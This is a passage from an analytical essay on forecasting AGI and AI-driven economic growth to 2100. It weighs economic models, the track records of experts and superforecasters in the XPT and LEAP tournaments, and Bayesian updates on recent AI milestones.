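But the result depends heavily on the speed of automation. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor, the superforecaster who predicted 32% growth in the survey, expects at least 30% by then, mainly because of earlier automation. In Cunningham's terms, this disagreement over the speed of automation is about AI and robots, even though it arises within an economist's model.

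*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent runaway progress in AI research if automation advances fast enough, because these bottlenecks can shrink before they stop the acceleration. The paper describes its evidence as indirect, and has no direct evidence of how much slow processes, such as long experiments, would hold research back. AI might speed up its own software development long before it could build houses or run power stations.

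A task can remain a bottleneck even after AI can do it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the limit on growth is the cost of having people check AI's work. If a machine can design a bridge in a minute but an engineer needs a month to approve it, a faster machine makes little difference. Someone who expects AI to become trustworthy enough to check its own work would reject this argument.

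Weak links may also slow AI's benefits without slowing its dangers. Jones points out that damaging one link can break a chain, so AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it could transform the economy. This is one reason someone could expect little extra growth and still worry a great deal about harm.

### Small estimates and slow adoption

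The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is the best-known low forecast, and Cunningham sets out the calculation behind it. About 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI, and firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. That is 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of labour costs on each one, and labour makes up a little under 60% of total costs, so the gain is:

0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

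Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and capital, by about 0.07 percentage points a year over a decade. He lowers the estimate to less than 0.53% over the whole decade because the early evidence comes from easy tasks, and AI may do worse at tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success.

The assumed cost saving limits the estimate as much as the number of automated tasks does. If firms automated every task but saved only 27% of labour costs, productivity would rise by about 15% over ten years, which is far from explosive growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but read the evidence differently. Their median estimate was that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. So economists can disagree widely about AI's effects even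 when they use the same method and look only a decade ahead.

Acemoglu argues that AI will do little valuable work in the next ten years. His 4.6% estimate is weak evidence about 2100 because it is based on what recent AI can do and what firms will soon find profitable. Someone could accept it and still think explosive growth is as likely as not once machines can do nearly everything.

The economists in the survey were told to suppose that machines could do most things by 2030, and most of them still said the economy would not change quickly. But the delays they cited could end before 2100. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity noticeably. If AGI arrived in 2050, the median date among LEAP's experts who assume it comes this century, the same delay would end in 2080.

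Slow adoption could still keep growth below 15% by spreading the gains over a longer period. If AI makes the economy ten times larger, growth averages about 26% a year over ten years, but only 6% over forty. An economist who expects the slower path could give the XPT's growth question a probability near zero while agreeing that AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

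## What past accuracy says about whom to believe

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but many of the people who made one also made forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their accuracy on those can help a reader choose between forecasts for 2100 only if the groups disagreed about the near term and that same disagreement explains why their forecasts for 2100 differ.

### Forecasts from 2022 that have come due

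By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. In four of them, AI did much better than most participants had expected. Three concerned benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports what probability each group had given to the actual outcomes:

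| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an earlier experiment from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress there too, and the true scores fell at the far upper end of what they had thought possible.

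Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. On climate technology, for example, experts expected more progress than superforecasters did and were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

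The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but in climate technology this made their forecasts less accurate. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have forecast AI better than the superforecasters and hydrogen worse, even without knowing much about either. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to general optimism about technology.

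Knowledge or forecasting skill did help, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot.

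Trend extrapolation can't settle the forecast for 2100, because the result depends on which trend we extend. World output has grown by a few per cent a year for decades, and if that continues, annual growth will not exceed 15% at any point this century. Epoch's Direct Approach instead extends past trends in training budgets and algorithms, and gives an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

### What one surprise is worth

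Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress. Bayes' rule says how far the IMO gold medal should move her. She multiplies her starting odds, 1 to 1, by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event on one view divided by its probability on the other:

8.6% / 2.3% ≈ 3.7

Her odds are now 3.7 to 1 in favour of the experts, a probability of about 79%. If AI had missed the gold medal, the ratio would have been 91.4% / 97.7%, or 0.94, and her confidence in the experts would have dropped only from 50% to 48%. When two groups both consider an event unlikely, we learn very little about which of them is right if it doesn't happen.

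She can't validly multiply the ratios for all four AI outcomes, which would give about 65 and make her more than 98% sure of the experts. Multiplying them would require the outcomes to be independent on each group's view, and they clearly aren't, because better language models raise scores on many tests at once.

In the extreme case, each group believes that either all four outcomes will happen or none will. Suppose the superforecasters give "all four" a 9.7% chance and the experts give it 24.6%. The first result then favours the experts by 2.5 to 1. After seeing it, both groups are certain of the other three, so those results add no evidence. The real outcomes were less tightly linked, so together they are stronger evidence than a single result, but they favour the experts by far less than 65 to 1.

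Even a large shift of trust towards the experts makes little difference to the chance of AGI by 2100, because the two groups nearly agree on it. Superforecasters gave about 75% to Bostrom affirming AGI by then, and experts 85%. A reader who trusts both equally would say 80%. With 79% of her trust on the experts, she would say:

0.79 × 85% + 0.21 × 75% ≈ 83%

For growth above 15% in a year, where the tournament medians were about 3% and 17%, the same step moves her probability from 10% to 14%. This change is harder to justify, though it looks proportionally bigger. Most of the disagreement about growth is about what capable AI would do to an economy, and scores on MATH or MMLU are poor evidence about that.

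Accuracy on the benchmark questions is a similarly limited guide to who is right about AGI. Those questions tested how well people foresaw three years of progress, while much of the doubt about AGI by 2100 concerns a catastrophe or a lasting halt in progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of existential and other long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. There could still be a weak link, because a score based on 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI, contains enough luck to hide one. The comparison also used estimates of risk rather than estimates of whether transformative AI will arrive.

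Murphy and colleagues made a comparable check in LEAP, using members of the public whose accuracy they knew from other studies. The correlations between accuracy and AI forecasts were weak. The strongest, 0.27, accounts for only about 7% of the variation. More accurate people tended to expect slower progress on particular applications, such as driverless taxis and drug discovery, but more investment in AI.

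Sarma and colleagues accept that track records can identify better forecasters, as the American intelligence agencies' tournament of 2011 to 2015 showed for short-range questions. They say it is an open problem whether this holds for long-range questions, and recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six months to two years ahead.

The next XPT questions come due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, but if he hasn't, it will be only about 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour, which is too little to vindicate them.

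### LEAP's forecasts so far

#### The Millennium Prize Problems

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

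Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, and released it on 20 November 2026. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct the next day. Two months earlier, OpenAI said one of its models had solved another of the seven, on the equations for how fluids move. Mathematicians thought OpenAI's proof looked correct but had not yet fully checked it, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* (2026).

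A forecast of 60% by 2040 is consistent with the event happening in 2026, but the early date surprised some panelists much more than others. A quarter of the experts had given at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. If we count the Riemann proof as the event they were forecasting, it favours the first group over the second by at least 5 to 1. One expert in ten had given 10% or less even by 2040.

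The proof doesn't help us decide whether to trust experts or superforecasters. Their medians for 2030 were 20.4% and 20.5%, so the likelihood ratio between the groups is almost 1. The public's forecasts were similar.

The question is also not officially settled, because LEAP's organisers will go by what the Clay Institute reports. Under the institute's rules, a solution must be published in a suitable outlet, two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. If the organisers read the question as he did, the answer for 2027 will be "no", and his 2% will earn an excellent score even though AI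 solved at least one of the problems in that period.

LEAP's wording can also be read more loosely, since it requires only a credible report from the Clay Institute that a solution has been found. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement historic but says there is value in evaluating the proof without haste.

The forecasters' written reasons are more informative here than their scores. Some people who gave low probabilities relied on the two-year rule, and the proof gives them no reason to change their minds about AI. Others argued that language models only match patterns and that the problems needed deep new concepts, or even a new kind of AI. One expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. People who gave high probabilities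 often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in January 2025 that his company might solve one of the problems within about a year and a half. He was wrong about which company would do it, but his timing was off by only a few months.

This affects forecasts for 2100 more directly than a benchmark score does. Anyone who doubted AGI this century because they thought present methods can't produce original ideas now has less reason for doubt. They still have some reason, because computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to AI, and because Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach.

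#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When the best model solved 19% of them, the median LEAP expert expected 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. More than three quarters of the experts had predicted a lower score. But the typical expert had given a 25% chance to a score of about 41% or more, so the result was only a mild surprise. Superforecasters had made similar predictions, so this result doesn't show which group is more accurate either.

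These forecasts cover only the first three tiers of difficulty. Epoch later added a fourth, with problems that can take specialists weeks or months. In September 2025, GPT-5 solved 24.8% of the problems in the first three tiers and 8.3% of those in Tier 4. A Tier 4 score is therefore not directly comparable with LEAP's 75%, although a model that solves most of Tier 4 has very probably passed 75% on the easier tiers.

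#### Task length

LEAP's forecasts of METR's task lengths started to look low before the survey had closed. When it opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks a model could complete 80% of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that experts expected by December.

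The experts' forecast amounts to a doubling about every seven months. If the record kept doubling at that rate from 8 May, it would reach about 6.6 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours early in 2027. This projection is only rough, because a slow period can follow one strong model. Superforecasters had expected eight-hour tasks in 2028 and experts in 2030, so a fast rise would favour the superforecasters. In the XPT, surprisingly fast progress had favoured the experts, so the group that did better on one set of AI questions could do worse on the next.

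### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected AI early

LEAP and the XPT recruited people with a wide range of views. Epoch reviewed a different kind of sample. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, had surveyed 421 people about what would happen in 2025, most of whom came through its newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. If people who expect HLMI early habitually exaggerate, this group's forecasts for 2025 should have been too high.

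| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
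| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters overshot on one of five benchmarks, clearly undershot on two and were almost exactly right on two. However, their median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate only because opposite errors offset each other. During the survey period, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement gave forecasts well below the final figure, and people who answered afterwards gave forecasts somewhat above it.

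Their worst mistake was underestimating revenue growth. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Epoch estimates that the true starting point was about $6.4 billion, so even tripling would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8 times. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70–87% for the benchmarks.

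This is some evidence against the view that enthusiasts predict AI's abilities well but exaggerate its usefulness. It doesn't show that explosive growth is coming, because $30 billion is a tiny part of world output.

Epoch also compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the early group averaged −0.014 and the later group 0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time, so a year of results gave no reason to prefer either group.

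One explanation is that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Epoch gives the example of Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ over how much progress towards AGI a rising benchmark score indicates, so they would still disagree even if both forecast every score perfectly. The test also covered a narrow range of views. About four fifths of the "later" group expected HLMI by 2040, so the test couldn't show how well people who doubt that AGI will come this century would have done.

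### Forecasters who changed their dates

A crowd's median can move because different people are answering, so following individuals is useful. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic at the AI Futures Project all moved their dates for AGI later. So did Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the Metaculus crowd, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly scores high in forecasting contests. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was unusual in moving his date earlier. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier, and so did other well-known forecasters who revised theirs between January and April.

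These comparisons are rough because forecasters define AGI differently and some have changed their own definitions. The revisions are also not independent, so five people who revise in the same direction may be reacting to the same piece of news.

A good forecaster may move her forecast later and then earlier. If she uses the evidence well, she can't know in advance which way her next revision will go, because if she knew, she would make it now. A long series of revisions in the same direction would be more worrying, because it would suggest that she reacts too little to new evidence each time.

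Such revisions hardly affect the probability for 2100. To see why, suppose that nothing blocks AI research for good, and that a forecaster's median wait for AGI is m years. A simple curve for the chance that it arrives within t years is:

P = 1 / (1 + (m/t)²)

This gives 50% when t equals m, as it should. Counting from the end of 2026, m is 4 for a median of 2030 and 9 for a median of 2035.

| AGI by the end of | Median 2030 | Median 2035 |
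|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 16% |
| 2040 | 92% | 71% |
| 2100 | 99.7% | 98.5% |

Moving the median back by five years cuts the chance for 2030 by two thirds but lowers the chance for 2100 by only about one percentage point. If the forecaster gives a 15% chance to obstacles that last beyond 2100, the five-year shift lowers her overall probability for 2100 from 85% to 84%. Raising that 15% to 25% would lower her overall probability by ten points without changing the dates in the table.

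The same five-year revision changes the probability of AGI by 2100 more for a forecaster who expects AGI later. On this curve, a median of 2076 implies a 69% chance, and moving the median to 2081 lowers it to 64%.
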